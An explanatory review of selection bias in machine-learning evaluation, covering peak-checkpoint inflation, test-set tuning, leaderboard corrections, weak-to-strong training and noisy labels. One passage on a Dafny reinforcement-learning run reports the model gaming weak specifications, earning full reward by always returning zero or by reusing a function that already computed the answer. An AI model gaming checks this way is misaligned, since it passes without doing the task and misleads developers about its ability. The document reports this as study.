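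In the same 60 runs, when the researchers chose a checkpoint by its accuracy on 32 validation examples, it was on average 0.31 points worse than the final one. The gap shrank to 0.26 points with 64 examples, 0.17 with 128 and 0.07 with 256. With the full set of 305 to 313, the chosen checkpoint was 0.01 points better. Going from 32 examples to the full set improved the choice by 0.32 points, but most of that improvement only made up for the harm of choosing on too few questions. At 70% accuracy, a score on 32 questions has a standard error of about 8 points, so a choice based on it is close to random.

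They then trained 12 new models on commonsense questions, with the whole procedure fixed beforehand. In a third analysis, they reanalysed 12 of the existing school-mathematics runs with a larger validation set. The original set's 305 examples came from only 244 questions, because some were reworded versions of the same problem. The new set had 1,024 distinct questions.

| Average effect of choosing by validation accuracy | 60 mathematics runs | 12 new commonsense runs | 12 runs with more validation questions |
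|---|---|---|---|
| Full validation set instead of 32 questions | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) | +0.87 (0.55 to 1.32) | +0.40 (0.06 to 0.66) |
| Compared with choosing by validation loss | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +1.05 (0.47 to 1.39) | +0.45 (−0.10 to 1.00) |
| Compared with the final checkpoint | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.09 (−0.06 to 0.22) | +0.35 (−0.36 to 1.34) |

*Differences in test accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals.*

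Chang and colleagues treat the rows of this table as three claims that need separate evidence. In the mathematics runs, choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy beat choosing by validation loss by 0.7 points, but so did keeping the last checkpoint. A paper could truthfully report only the first comparison, and readers might conclude that choosing a checkpoint is better than keeping the last one.

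An interval that contains zero is consistent with a small gain, a small loss or no difference, so it does not prove that two methods are equally good. To show practical equality, researchers would have to name a margin that is too small to matter and find the whole interval inside it. Chang and colleagues set no such margin. A reader who considers half a point negligible could accept −0.27 to +0.24 as good evidence that the average difference is negligible, but could not conclude this for the 12 runs with more validation questions, where the interval includes gains of more than a point.

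The averages may also hide real differences between configurations. In the mathematics runs, choosing a checkpoint by validation accuracy helped in 9 of 19 configurations and hurt in 10. Many of these differences will be noise because each configuration had only a few runs, but the method could still have a real benefit for particular models.

### Choosing training settings on the test set

Much public code chooses settings or checkpoints on the same data it uses for the reported score. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of this in 36,000 trained models. They used eight architectures (model designs) on each of five benchmarks. They trained models from scratch for the two benchmarks that involve classifying images or simple signals, and fine-tuned existing models for the three language benchmarks.

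For every architecture they did 30 paired runs, each with a new random split of the data into training, validation and test sets. In each run they drew 30 random combinations of settings such as learning rate, training length and seed, and trained one model with each. They then picked the model with the highest validation accuracy and the model with the highest test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set. A run here is a whole search over 30 models, not a single training run with its checkpoints, but the measured difference is still peak accuracy minus validation-selected accuracy.

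On average, the difference between the two models' test scores equals the selection bias. The validation and test sets are the same size and come from the same data, so choosing on either one gives equally good models on average. The test score of the model chosen on validation data is unbiased. If the model chosen on the test set scores higher on average, the excess must come from choosing and scoring it on the same questions.

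| Benchmark | Task | Test examples | Standard error of one score | Measured inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | sorting photographs into ten classes | 11,040 | 0.2 | 0.08 to 0.18 |
| CoLA | judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1,763 | 0.9 | 0.20 to 0.85 |
| MNIST-1D | recognising digits from simple signals | 736 | 1.8 | 0.72 to 1.56 |
| MRPC | judging whether two sentences mean the same | 750 | 1.3 | 0.99 to 1.58 |
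| RTE | judging whether one sentence follows from another | 509 | 2.1 | 1.26 to 2.81 |

*Inflation is the range over eight architectures, in percentage points. The standard errors follow from the average accuracy on each benchmark and the number of test examples.*

Averaged over the architectures, the inflation was between half a standard error and one standard error on every benchmark. For 30 equally good models with independent errors, it would be about two standard errors. It should be smaller when errors are correlated and some configurations are clearly bad. On CIFAR-10, both rules led to the same test score in 48% of runs, almost always because they picked the same model. On MRPC, the scores matched in only 13% of runs.

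The gain also disappeared on new data. Fregonara and colleagues retested the chosen CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new images from the same source. The models chosen on test data scored 86.12%, and those chosen on validation data scored 86.16%. When the researchers used the new images to choose models, the score was 86.55%, so scores were inflated on whichever images they used to choose.

They call the effect small because it was below one standard deviation of run-to-run variation in 35 of the 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark. It is small compared with the variation in a single run, but it matters more for averages over several runs, because averaging reduces the variation but not the bias. On MRPC, the standard deviation between runs and the average inflation were both about 1.3 points. Averaging over 30 runs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.24 points, about a fifth of the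 inflation.

### When one side searches and the other does not

The same 36,000 models show how the inflation affects rankings. When Fregonara and colleagues chose one architecture's settings on the test set while its rivals kept the settings chosen on validation data, 18 of the 40 models overtook at least one rival. When they chose all settings on the test set, only 2 of the 40 did. Each of those two swapped places with the model ranked just above it, and the gap between them was far smaller than the variation between runs. The best model was the same on every benchmark.

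These rankings used averages over 30 runs, and few research teams have the compute for that many. Within individual runs, making every choice on the test set still reversed the order of an average of 2.5 of the 28 pairs of models on RTE and 3.6 on MRPC. Most of the architectures' scores were also far enough apart that some inflation would not change their order. Fine-tuning methods can score much closer together, like the three in Kialy and Ben-Artzi's comparison that were within 0.4 points of one another.

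Tuning on the test set inflated some models' scores more than others, even though all the models were treated the same way. On RTE, the weakest model gained 2.81 points and the strongest gained 1.26. The weakest model stayed last only because it was almost 6 points behind the next one. On four of the five benchmarks, weaker models tended to gain more, so the gaps between models looked slightly smaller than they were.

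A fair comparison also requires selecting from the same number of candidates for each system. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated two systems of identical quality on 500 questions. One had 3 candidate versions and the other had between 3 and 50, and each system's reported score was that of its best candidate.

| Candidates in the larger search | Excess in its best score (points) | Share of trials in which it scored higher (%) |
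|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 48 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 62 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 76 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 86 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 94 |

The excess grew by a factor of 2.7 between 3 and 50 candidates, as expected from the multipliers m(3) = 0.85 and m(50) = 2.25. Errors are probably more correlated among checkpoints from one run than they were in the simulation, so 50 checkpoints would gain less than 4 points. The error would still have the same direction, and when the systems are identical, even a small bias decides the winner most of the time.

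### Estimating the bias from the scores themselves

Researchers who have no second set of questions can try to estimate the bias from the answers they already have. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, developed such a correction for public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a common set of tasks. It needs a record of which tasks each model solved. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software engineering tasks with 173 ranked models, it works as follows:

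1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats, and find the model with the highest score on them.
2. Subtract that model's score on all 500 tasks from its score in the draw.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by √(268/500), because a smaller sample has larger errors.

Each draw has fewer tasks than the original set so that the added noise is larger than the small gaps between the top models, which may be due to luck. With 500 tasks in each draw, these gaps would influence the result as if they were real. Because all models answer the same drawn tasks, the method also accounts for the correlation between their errors without estimating ρ.

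The two leading models had both scored 79.2%, and the correction lowered this to 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues grouped together models whose order could not be determined from the tasks, and the leading group contained 13 of the 173 models. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

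To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times, each time ranking the models on one half and rescoring them on the other. Without the correction, the top model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks. The correction reduced this to 0.73 points. Nearly a third of the error remains, so the corrected score is a weaker guide than a score on fresh questions. The method is not specific to leaderboards, and a developer could apply it to the checkpoints of one run, though they did not test this.

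Zhang and colleagues propose a different correction for systems whose developers search for good prompts or programs. Once the search is over, they fix the list of candidates and randomly split a fresh pool of questions into two halves. They use one half to weight the candidates, giving higher weights to better scores, and then take the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the other half. They report the mean of this weighted average over ten such splits. In their simulation, the estimate's average error never exceeded 0.3 points, while the best score was up to 4.0 points too high.

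They also tried it on eleven real language models, which answered questions in mathematics and law. With two search methods and four search budgets, this made 176 combinations. Averaged by subject and search method, the winning candidate's score was between 1.0 and 3.1 points above their reference value. Most of this gap is probably the ordinary difference between a good candidate and an average one, rather than the winner's curse, the disappointment to expect after picking the highest score. This is because the reference value is the performance of the weighted mixture, and the weights are nearly equal. Under the same settings, checkpoint 4 of the invented run would get a weight of 10.5% on the hard set and the weakest checkpoints 9.8% each. The reported accuracy would be about 33%, practically the average of the ten checkpoints.

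Zhang and colleagues draw this distinction in a further analysis, which compares each reported score with what the same rule would achieve on new questions. The winner's score was 0.22 points too high on average, while their own estimate was 0.05 points too low. However, the typical error of their estimate, in either direction, was slightly larger, at 0.24 points compared with 0.22 for the winner's score. The analysis simulates new questions by redrawing from the observed results, which treats the observed gaps between candidates as real. If all candidates were equally good, this would make the bias look about 30% smaller than it is, but the true bias would still be only about 0.3 points, far below 3 points.

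The correction thus solves a problem that was severe in the simulation but mild in these 176 real cases. It also describes a random choice among candidates, whereas a developer normally releases a single model.

### Fair rankings and inflated gains

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers can reasonably compare results if all come from tuning on the test set, though they do not want the practice to become normal. Xu and colleagues conclude that rankings at the top of leaderboards are fragile. These findings are compatible because averages over 30 runs with equal searches can put clearly different models in the right order, but one score per model cannot reliably order models a fraction of a point apart.

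Even when the ranking is correct, the reported gains over the base model are too large, because the base model has only one score and so lacks the upward bias of a peak. Suppose a second method with ten checkpoints reaches a peak of 41% on the invented run's hard set, against 38% for the first. If both peaks are about 3 points too high, the 3-point difference between the methods is right on average, but the gains of 11 and 8 points over the base model are still too large. Papers on easy-to-hard generalisation usually report the gain over the base model, and treating the trained models equally does not correct it.

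The same problem arises when comparing against a default configuration. On RTE, the average inflation of 1.8 points would be enough to make settings that changed nothing look like an improvement. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) found that in about 10% of cases, tuning on validation data even led to a configuration that performed worse on new data than the default or the first one tried. A test on fresh questions would reveal such a loss, while the score used to choose the configuration would show a gain or a tie.

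### Conditions under which the results could differ

The training setup used by Chang and colleagues favoured the final checkpoint. They trained on about 2,700 examples per task for a few hundred steps and lowered the learning rate steadily until the end, so late checkpoints probably changed little. None of these experiments deliberately used wrong training answers, which can make accuracy fall steeply late in training. Choosing an earlier checkpoint was clearly worthwhile in some tests, such as the medical-image test by Ma and colleagues, and an average gain of 0.05 points from small, stable runs is not evidence against it.

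Random search may also understate the bias. Fregonara and colleagues drew all 30 configurations independently, and they note that a developer who uses each test score to decide what to try next could fit the test set more closely. Their only larger search tried 100 configurations for one small network with 10,000 test examples, and the inflation remained small compared with the variation between runs.

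The test sets were large compared with many hard sets, and none of the experiments scored easy and hard questions separately. If the bias Chang and colleagues measured grows in proportion to the standard error, then for the invented run's hard and easy sets it would be close to the normal formula's value at ρ = 0.8.

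## Training runs whose accuracy rises and then falls

When some training labels are wrong, a model often learns the general pattern first and the errors later, so its accuracy on correctly labelled questions rises and then falls. This peak is not due only to chance, whereas chance explains most of the best checkpoint's lead in the runs of Chang and colleagues. A developer would want to keep the checkpoint at the peak, but may need correct labels to find it.

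### The pattern first, the errors later

*Reason to Rote* (2025) followed language models as they learned addition from examples that included wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct sum for nearly 100% of the mislabelled training examples, although they had never seen the correct answers to those examples. They began to reproduce the wrong answers only after that.

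The likely reason is that correct examples all support the same rule, so learning one helps the model with the others, whereas it has to learn each random error separately. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) derived a similar effect for reinforcement learning, in which correct answers become more likely early in training, even on questions with wrong labels, because training on the other questions improves the model. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proved, for a simplified case of training on a weaker model's labels, that there is a stopping time at which the stronger model predicts the true label of every training example. The formula for that time contains quantities that a developer would not normally know, such as the strength of the signal in the data.

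Models do not always learn correct labels before wrong ones. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on arithmetic with the whole dataset in every step learned the wrong labels faster than the correct ones in the first epochs.

Accuracy does not always fall once a model has learned the errors. The models in *Reason to Rote* memorised their wrong sums and still finished with nearly perfect accuracy on new sums. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained image models to tell cats from dogs and added 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels, a fifth of the training set. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the car labels. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and stopping them early brought no visible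 benefit.

In both of these experiments, a memorised error had little bearing on other examples, so a large enough model could store it without getting many others wrong. A weak supervisor's errors, however, usually follow a pattern. If the supervisor consistently mislabels one type of question, a model that learns to do the same will also get new questions of that type wrong.

### Weak-to-strong training

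Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied such errors at the AI company OpenAI. They wanted to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and so give them partly wrong labels. In their experiments a small language model stood in for the human supervisor:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
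2. Let it answer new questions, and fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on those answers.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it is as good as a model trained on correct labels. With GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of the much older GPT-2, the PGR was typically about 0.5 on language tasks. It was only about 0.1 on reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

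When the student was only slightly stronger than the supervisor, its accuracy usually rose throughout training. When it was much stronger, its accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before it had seen all the training data once, so repeated exposure to the same examples cannot explain the fall. Burns and colleagues concluded that the student was learning to imitate the supervisor's errors. They argue that, with unlimited training data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should copy its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of 0.

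Burns and colleagues also measured the gain from stopping training at the step with the highest accuracy on correct test labels. Compared with training to the end, this typically raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 0.05 on reward modelling and 0.15 on language tasks. On the language tasks, using the weak labels to choose the step gave a PGR 0.10 lower, so it achieved only about a third of the possible gain. They describe choosing the step by correct test labels as cheating and say that it is not a valid method.

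Some of these gains must come from picking the highest of several noisy accuracies, and according to a footnote in the paper, the best accuracies may be slightly too high. But luck should raise the peak for every pair of models, and the fall appeared mainly when the student was much stronger than its supervisor. The researchers also tried adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when these contradict the weak labels. For the most unequal pairs, this reduced the advantage of using correct labels rather than weak ones to decide when to stop training from 0.15 to roughly 0.05. Changing the training method would not reduce test noise in this way, so most of the decline was probably real.

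### How a small gap magnifies the peak

Suppose the invented run is a weak-to-strong experiment. The weak supervisor scores 30% on the hard set, the same as the base model, and the strong ceiling is 40%. The final checkpoint, at 32%, has a performance gap recovered (PGR) of (32 − 30)/(40 − 30) = 0.2. Checkpoint 4, at 38%, has a PGR of 0.8.

With a gap of 10 points, each point of accuracy adds 0.1 to the PGR. If the peak is 3 points too high, which is about the expected lift on this hard set, the PGR is 0.3 too high. The same 3 points would make it 0.6 too high with a gap of 5 points, but only 0.1 too high with a gap of 30 points.

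Using the peak for the ceiling as well still makes the PGR too high if both peaks are too high by the same amount, because adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction below 1 moves it towards 1. Suppose the weak model's accuracy is 30%, the student's true accuracy is 32% and the ceiling's is 40%. If both peaks are 3 points too high, the PGR is (35 − 30)/(43 − 30) = 0.38 instead of 0.2.

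In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce overfitting to a weak model's wrong labels by removing them, rather than by stopping training before the strong student model learned them. The weak model answers each question ten times, and the student trains only on questions where one answer is frequent enough. The researchers then have the trained student answer the discarded questions and keep only its more consistent answers. Finally, a fresh copy of the strong model trains on both sets.

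| Models, on school mathematics | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | PGR before | PGR after | Implied gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 75.2 | 81.5 | 0.07 | 1.21 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek | 62.4 | 72.9 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 27 |

*"Before" is ordinary weak-to-strong training. The last column follows from the other four.*

DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 10.5 points and Llama's by 6.3, but DeepSeek's PGR rose by only 0.39, compared with 1.13 for Llama. Both accuracy gains are large compared with the standard error, which is about 1.1 points for Llama on the 1,319 test questions. Smaller differences are less certain. The second stage raised Llama's PGR by 0.22, which amounts to 1.2 points of accuracy, or 16 questions. The final PGR of 1.21 puts the student above the ceiling by only about 1.1 points. Shi and colleagues also report these as peak values after trying several consistency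 thresholds, which adds some selection bias.

Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but beyond a certain threshold the student model got worse. The weak model was least consistent on the hardest questions, so filtering removed those first. On competition mathematics, the average difficulty of the training questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale.

### Stopping on the weak labels

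A developer who has no correct labels can still use the supervisor's labels to decide when to stop training. The research group EleutherAI did this with an 8-billion-parameter student and a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. It used four separate datasets: correctly labelled examples to train the supervisor, weakly labelled ones to train the student, more weakly labelled ones to decide when to stop, and correctly labelled ones for the final test. The stopping decision used no correct labels, so the student's score involved no oracle selection.

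The PGR was positive on all 21 datasets where a difference could be measured. On four others, every model was nearly perfect. Students can thus outperform their supervisors even when the checkpoint is chosen without correct labels. The experiment did not measure how much better the students would have been at their true peaks. The supervisor and student were also closer in size than the pairs for which Burns and colleagues saw the steepest declines.

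EleutherAI also tried other loss functions, relabelling by the student, and filters based on the student's internal activations. None consistently improved the results. The confidence term from Burns and colleagues came closest, with better results on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average gain was not statistically significant. The group concluded that researchers still need a more reliable source of truth to check whether a model has generalised as intended, even when it has.

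### A labelling method that collapsed

The same difficulty arises when a model produces its own labels. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), an algorithm by Wen and colleagues, labels a dataset without human labels by searching for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that a language model can predict from one another. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce its results with the published code and confirmed with the original researchers that they were using the same settings.

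On Alpaca, a dataset for judging which of two chatbot responses is better, label accuracy rose to about 75%, then collapsed to about 46% before the algorithm had finished labelling 256 examples. On a second dataset, where the task was to tell whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, label accuracy rose to about 65%, then gradually fell to about 60%.

Random guessing on Alpaca would give 50% accuracy, with a standard error of about 3 points for 256 labels. The final labels were therefore no better than guesses, and the 29-point fall is far too large to be due to chance. The smaller fall on the blog posts could more easily be due to chance.

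Shrivastava and colleagues chose not to report 75% as the algorithm's accuracy on Alpaca because the method is unsupervised, so a user could not count on having a good enough validation set to decide when to stop. They wrote that "it would be unfair to just report early-stopped performance", especially when the period of high accuracy is short.

Peak accuracy shows that the algorithm can produce fairly good labels, so it is reasonable to use it in a study of why the algorithm fails. It would be misleading as a measure of the method's performance, because the method would then include a rule for stopping at the peak, and that rule would need the labels that the method is supposed to replace.

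Some of the simpler methods also collapsed when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, with accuracy falling to between 50 and 55% within one or two epochs. In these runs, the model labelled a batch of data, trained on it, and then labelled the next batch. Creating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse, which suggests that the model was amplifying its own errors from batch to batch. With the smaller training sets, however, one of the methods did significantly worse with fixed labels.

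### Best, last and validation-selected scores

Researchers who study wrong labels have long had to deal with accuracy that rises and then falls during training. According to Ma and colleagues, most studies report either the best test accuracy or the average over the last few epochs, and neither shows what a developer could achieve in practice. The table adds results from their benchmark of more realistic label errors, again with ordinary training, which has no special protection against wrong labels.

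| Images and source of the wrong labels | Best (%) | Validation-selected (%) | Last epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue, 50% plausible errors | 76.6 | 76.3 | 56.5 |
| Tissue, 90% plausible errors | 20.8 | 11.1 | 15.1 |
| Eyes, labels from community health workers | 61.5 | 59.4 | 46.4 |
| Chest X-rays, labels extracted automatically from reports | 43.1 | 34.3 | 37.1 |

*Averages over three seeds. "Plausible errors" are wrong labels drawn according to the mistakes that a trained network considers likely.*

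The eye images are the closest to weak supervision, because less specialised staff labelled the training images and experts supplied the correct labels. Accuracy was 15.1 points lower at the end of training than at the best epoch, and choosing the epoch with the imperfect validation labels recovered 13.0 of those points.

On the chest X-rays, the model selected with validation labels scored 2.8 points below the average of the last epochs. That difference is uncertain because the validation-selected score varied by about 3 points between seeds. The best score was almost 9 points above the validation-selected one, so reporting only the best would overstate what a hospital could expect from selecting a model this way.

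### When wrong validation labels are good enough

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that labels with many errors can still identify a good checkpoint under two assumptions. The first is that the noise is class-conditional, meaning the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the particular question. The second is that, for every true class, the correct label is more likely than any single wrong one.

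Let P(i) be the share of questions whose true class is i, C(i, j) the probability that the model answers j when the truth is i, and T(i, j) the probability that the label is j when the truth is i. Under the first assumption, the model's answer and the label are independent once the true class is known, so

accuracy on noisy labels = Σᵢ P(i) Σⱼ C(i, j) T(i, j).

For each true class i, the inner sum is a weighted average of the probabilities T(i, j). By the second assumption, T(i, i) is the largest of them, so the average is highest when the model always answers i. A perfect model therefore gets the highest possible score on noisy labels, which is 1 minus the labels' overall error rate.

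The argument also covers models that are nearly perfect. Let g be the smallest difference between T(i, i) and any T(i, j) with j ≠ i. Every wrong answer costs at least g on average, so

true error rate ≤ (highest possible noisy accuracy − model's noisy accuracy) / g.

Suppose there are two classes and 20% of the labels in each are wrong. Then g is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a perfect model scores 80% on the noisy labels. A checkpoint that scores 74% has a true error rate of at most 0.06/0.6 = 10%.

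A real validation set is only a sample. Chen and colleagues show that, with 1,000 noisy examples, a model's noisy accuracy is at most 4.8 points below its measured value with 99% probability. This holds for one model fixed in advance, but for the best of ten checkpoints the same formula gives 5.9 points, because any of the ten could have a lucky score. Wrong labels also make checkpoints harder to tell apart. In the example with g = 0.6, a true difference of 3 points shrinks to 1.8 points on the noisy labels, so a developer needs nearly three times as many questions to detect it.

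Choosing the checkpoint with the best validation score often works well. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, with 40% of the labels changed at random, the last epoch reached 74.2% accuracy, while the checkpoint that scored best on 5,000 noisy validation images reached 90.1%.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect model would rank first, but the checkpoints of a real run are all imperfect, and noisy labels can rank two imperfect models in the wrong order. In *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, Toner and Storkey (2024) proved that noisy accuracy is guaranteed to pick the best model from any set only when every wrong label is equally likely and all classes and questions have the same error rate. In one of their examples, 42% of the labels were wrong and each class had one typical wrong label. Choosing the size of a decision tree by noisy accuracy produced a tree 18 points worse than the best one.

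Neural networks did much better than this theory would predict. Across ten datasets and six loss functions, using noisy labels to decide when to stop training worked as well as using correct ones in 93% of cases. Toner and Storkey counted a case as equal when the ranges of variation over three runs overlapped, a generous criterion. Still, the result held for several kinds of noise that the theory's guarantee doesn't cover.

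Noise is class-preserving if, for every individual question, the most likely label is also the correct one. In these tests, stopping on noisy labels matched stopping on correct ones up to the noise level at which this condition failed, and got worse immediately beyond it. This may also explain why the validation labels stopped being useful in the second row of the medical table. With 90% plausible errors, some wrong label is more likely than the correct one for most images.

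### A supervisor that is wrong on the hard questions

The guarantees do not cover a typical weak supervisor, which is usually right on easy questions and often wrong on hard ones. Its errors depend on the question, so the noise is not class-conditional. Burns and colleagues point out that such errors are much harder to deal with than uniform noise. The weaker condition of class-preserving noise also fails. If a supervisor always gives the same answer to a question, that answer is the most likely label, so the condition fails on every question the supervisor gets wrong, even if its accuracy on easy questions is high.

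Suppose the supervisor in the invented run answers 30 of the 100 hard questions correctly, and its answers serve as validation labels. The student has gradually learned some of the supervisor's mistakes.

| Hard questions | Checkpoint 4 | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Student and supervisor both right | 22 | 22 |
| Student right, supervisor wrong | 16 | 10 |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 8 | 18 |
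| Student wrong, with a different answer | 54 | 50 |
| **True accuracy** | **38%** | **32%** |
| **Accuracy on the supervisor's labels** | **30%** | **40%** |

The final checkpoint scores 10 points higher against the weak labels, although it is 6 points less accurate on this set. A larger validation set would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

Weak labels can still be useful for choosing a checkpoint. A student may learn the supervisor's correct answers much faster than its errors, in which case its agreement with the weak labels rises at first because its answers are becoming more accurate. The language tasks of Burns and colleagues probably fell between this case and one where weak labels are useless, since using them to decide when to stop training gave some of the possible gain but not most of it. If human annotators make different mistakes on the same hard question,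 the correct answer may still be the most common one. The dangerous errors are those that the supervisor makes consistently and the student can learn to predict.

### A reinforcement-learning run with a falling validation score

A rise followed by a fall can have other causes. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with software that can prove that a program meets a formal specification. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed this check, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Every five training steps, Tan tested the model on 265 held-out problems, with one attempt at each.

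| Step | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.022 |
| 430 (best validation reward) | 0.595 | 0.581 |
| 500 (end) | 0.752 | 0.539 |

Tan interprets the last 70 steps as a sign of overfitting, because training reward rose while validation reward fell. The large improvement since the start is clearly real, but the fall is only 0.042, and a single validation score on 265 problems has a standard error of about 0.03. If the last 20 checkpoints tested were equally good, the highest of their scores would be too high by an average of 0.025 if the correlation between their errors were 0.8, and by 0.040 if it were 0.5. The lower correlation is plausible because the model made a single random attempt at each problem. Luck could therefore account for most or all of the fall. The rise in training reward supports Tan's interpretation, but each training step used only 16 problems,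 so the reward at a single step could be off by as much as 0.1.

Some specifications were so weak that a trivial program satisfied them. One required only that the result not be negative, so the model earned full reward by always returning zero. Others contained a function that already computed the answer. Tan found these cases by inspecting the same five validation problems throughout the run, too few to show how common such cases were in the whole set. The peak of 0.581 therefore overstates the model's programming ability, and testing on a new set of similar problems would not reveal this.

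Tan then removed unsuitable problems and trained again. The reward on 230 held-out problems rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120 and fell to 0.097 by step 150. This fall is more than four standard errors even if the errors in the two scores are independent, so it was almost certainly real. Overfitting would not explain it, because the reward on the training problems also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090.

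Each of these curves comes from one training run. Retesting the two saved checkpoints on fresh problems could settle whether the first model really declined, but only repeated runs could show whether the method tends to peak around step 430. A developer who wanted to use step 430 as a stopping rule would have to choose it before seeing the results of those runs.

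## Experiments that train at one difficulty and test at another

In the hypothetical run, the developer trained on easy questions and tracked accuracy on 100 hard ones. The way the developer chose the hard questions affects how much a gain on them shows about easy-to-hard generalisation. One common way of choosing them makes a model look better at the second measurement even without training in between.

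### How researchers build a hard set

Many researchers rely on human judgements of difficulty. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* used school grades to sort ARC, a collection of American school science questions, with grades 3 to 5 as easy and grade 8 as hard. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it measured difficulty by the number of steps in a human-written solution, with 2 or 3 steps as easy and 6 to 11 as hard. The paper also tried expert ratings, the kind of thinking a question requires, and the length of questions and answers. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose on every measure, but the measures correlated only weakly with one another.

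Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the difficulty of questions together with the ability of the people who answer them. Kordi and colleagues applied it to language models. In the simplest version, the Rasch model,

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

where θ is the ability of the model and β the difficulty of the question. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Kordi and colleagues fitted this formula to public results from between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset, sorted the questions by β and cut each dataset into ten equal bins. Using a random quarter of the models gave almost the same order. A more elaborate formula with extra parameters did worse, because it put questions that no model could answer in the middle of the scale.

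The resulting order can look odd to a person. The hardest bin included a third-grade question about pushing a ball in the direction it is already rolling, and the easiest included an eighth-grade question about the effects of a dam. The number of solution steps correlated with estimated difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, but at −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

A third method uses only the model that the developer is about to train. The model attempts every question several times, and the questions it never gets right become the hard set. Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Distillation*, counted a question as hard if the model failed all 16 attempts. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, required 8 failures out of 8 when they sorted training data for models that work with images and text. The method takes little compute and needs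 no human ratings, but every base model gets its own hard set. Deshmukh and colleagues found 1,991 hard problems in MATH for Qwen3-8B and 4,046 for OLMo-2-7B, so the two models' hard accuracies are not comparable.

### Questions that only looked hard

Suppose a model solves a question in 5% of its attempts. It fails 16 independent attempts with probability 0.95¹⁶ = 0.44. If it does, the question enters the hard set with a recorded accuracy of zero. The model will still be right in 5% of later attempts, so comparing its later accuracy with the recorded zero will show a gain even though it has learned nothing.

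Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is the counterpart of the selection bias in a peak score: a checkpoint chosen for a high score has probably been lucky, and a question chosen for a low score has probably been unlucky. If q is the model's true success rate on a question, the expected accuracy of the untrained model when it tries the hard set again is

average of q(1 − q)ᵏ / average of (1 − q)ᵏ,

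where k is the number of failures required and both averages run over the whole pool. The table works this out for an imaginary pool of 1,000 questions and k = 16.

| True success rate | Questions in the pool | Expected in the hard set | Of these, right on one new attempt | Right at least once in 16 new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 100 | 44 | 2.2 | 24.6 |
| 20% | 100 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
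| 90% | 700 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **147** | **2.8 (1.9%)** | **27.4 (19%)** |

The untrained model appears to improve from 0 to 1.9% if the developer counts single attempts, and from 0 to 19% if one success in 16 attempts is enough. This apparent improvement is much larger if a question needs fewer failures to count as hard. If one wrong answer were enough, the set would contain 345 questions, and the same model would get 24% of them right on its next attempt.

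To measure the effect, Deshmukh and colleagues had the untrained Qwen3-8B make 16 new attempts at each of 127 hard MATH problems that it had already failed 16 times. It was right in 1.3% of the new attempts and solved 15% of the problems at least once. On 2,885 hard problems from four other collections, the figures were 1.1% and 11.4%.

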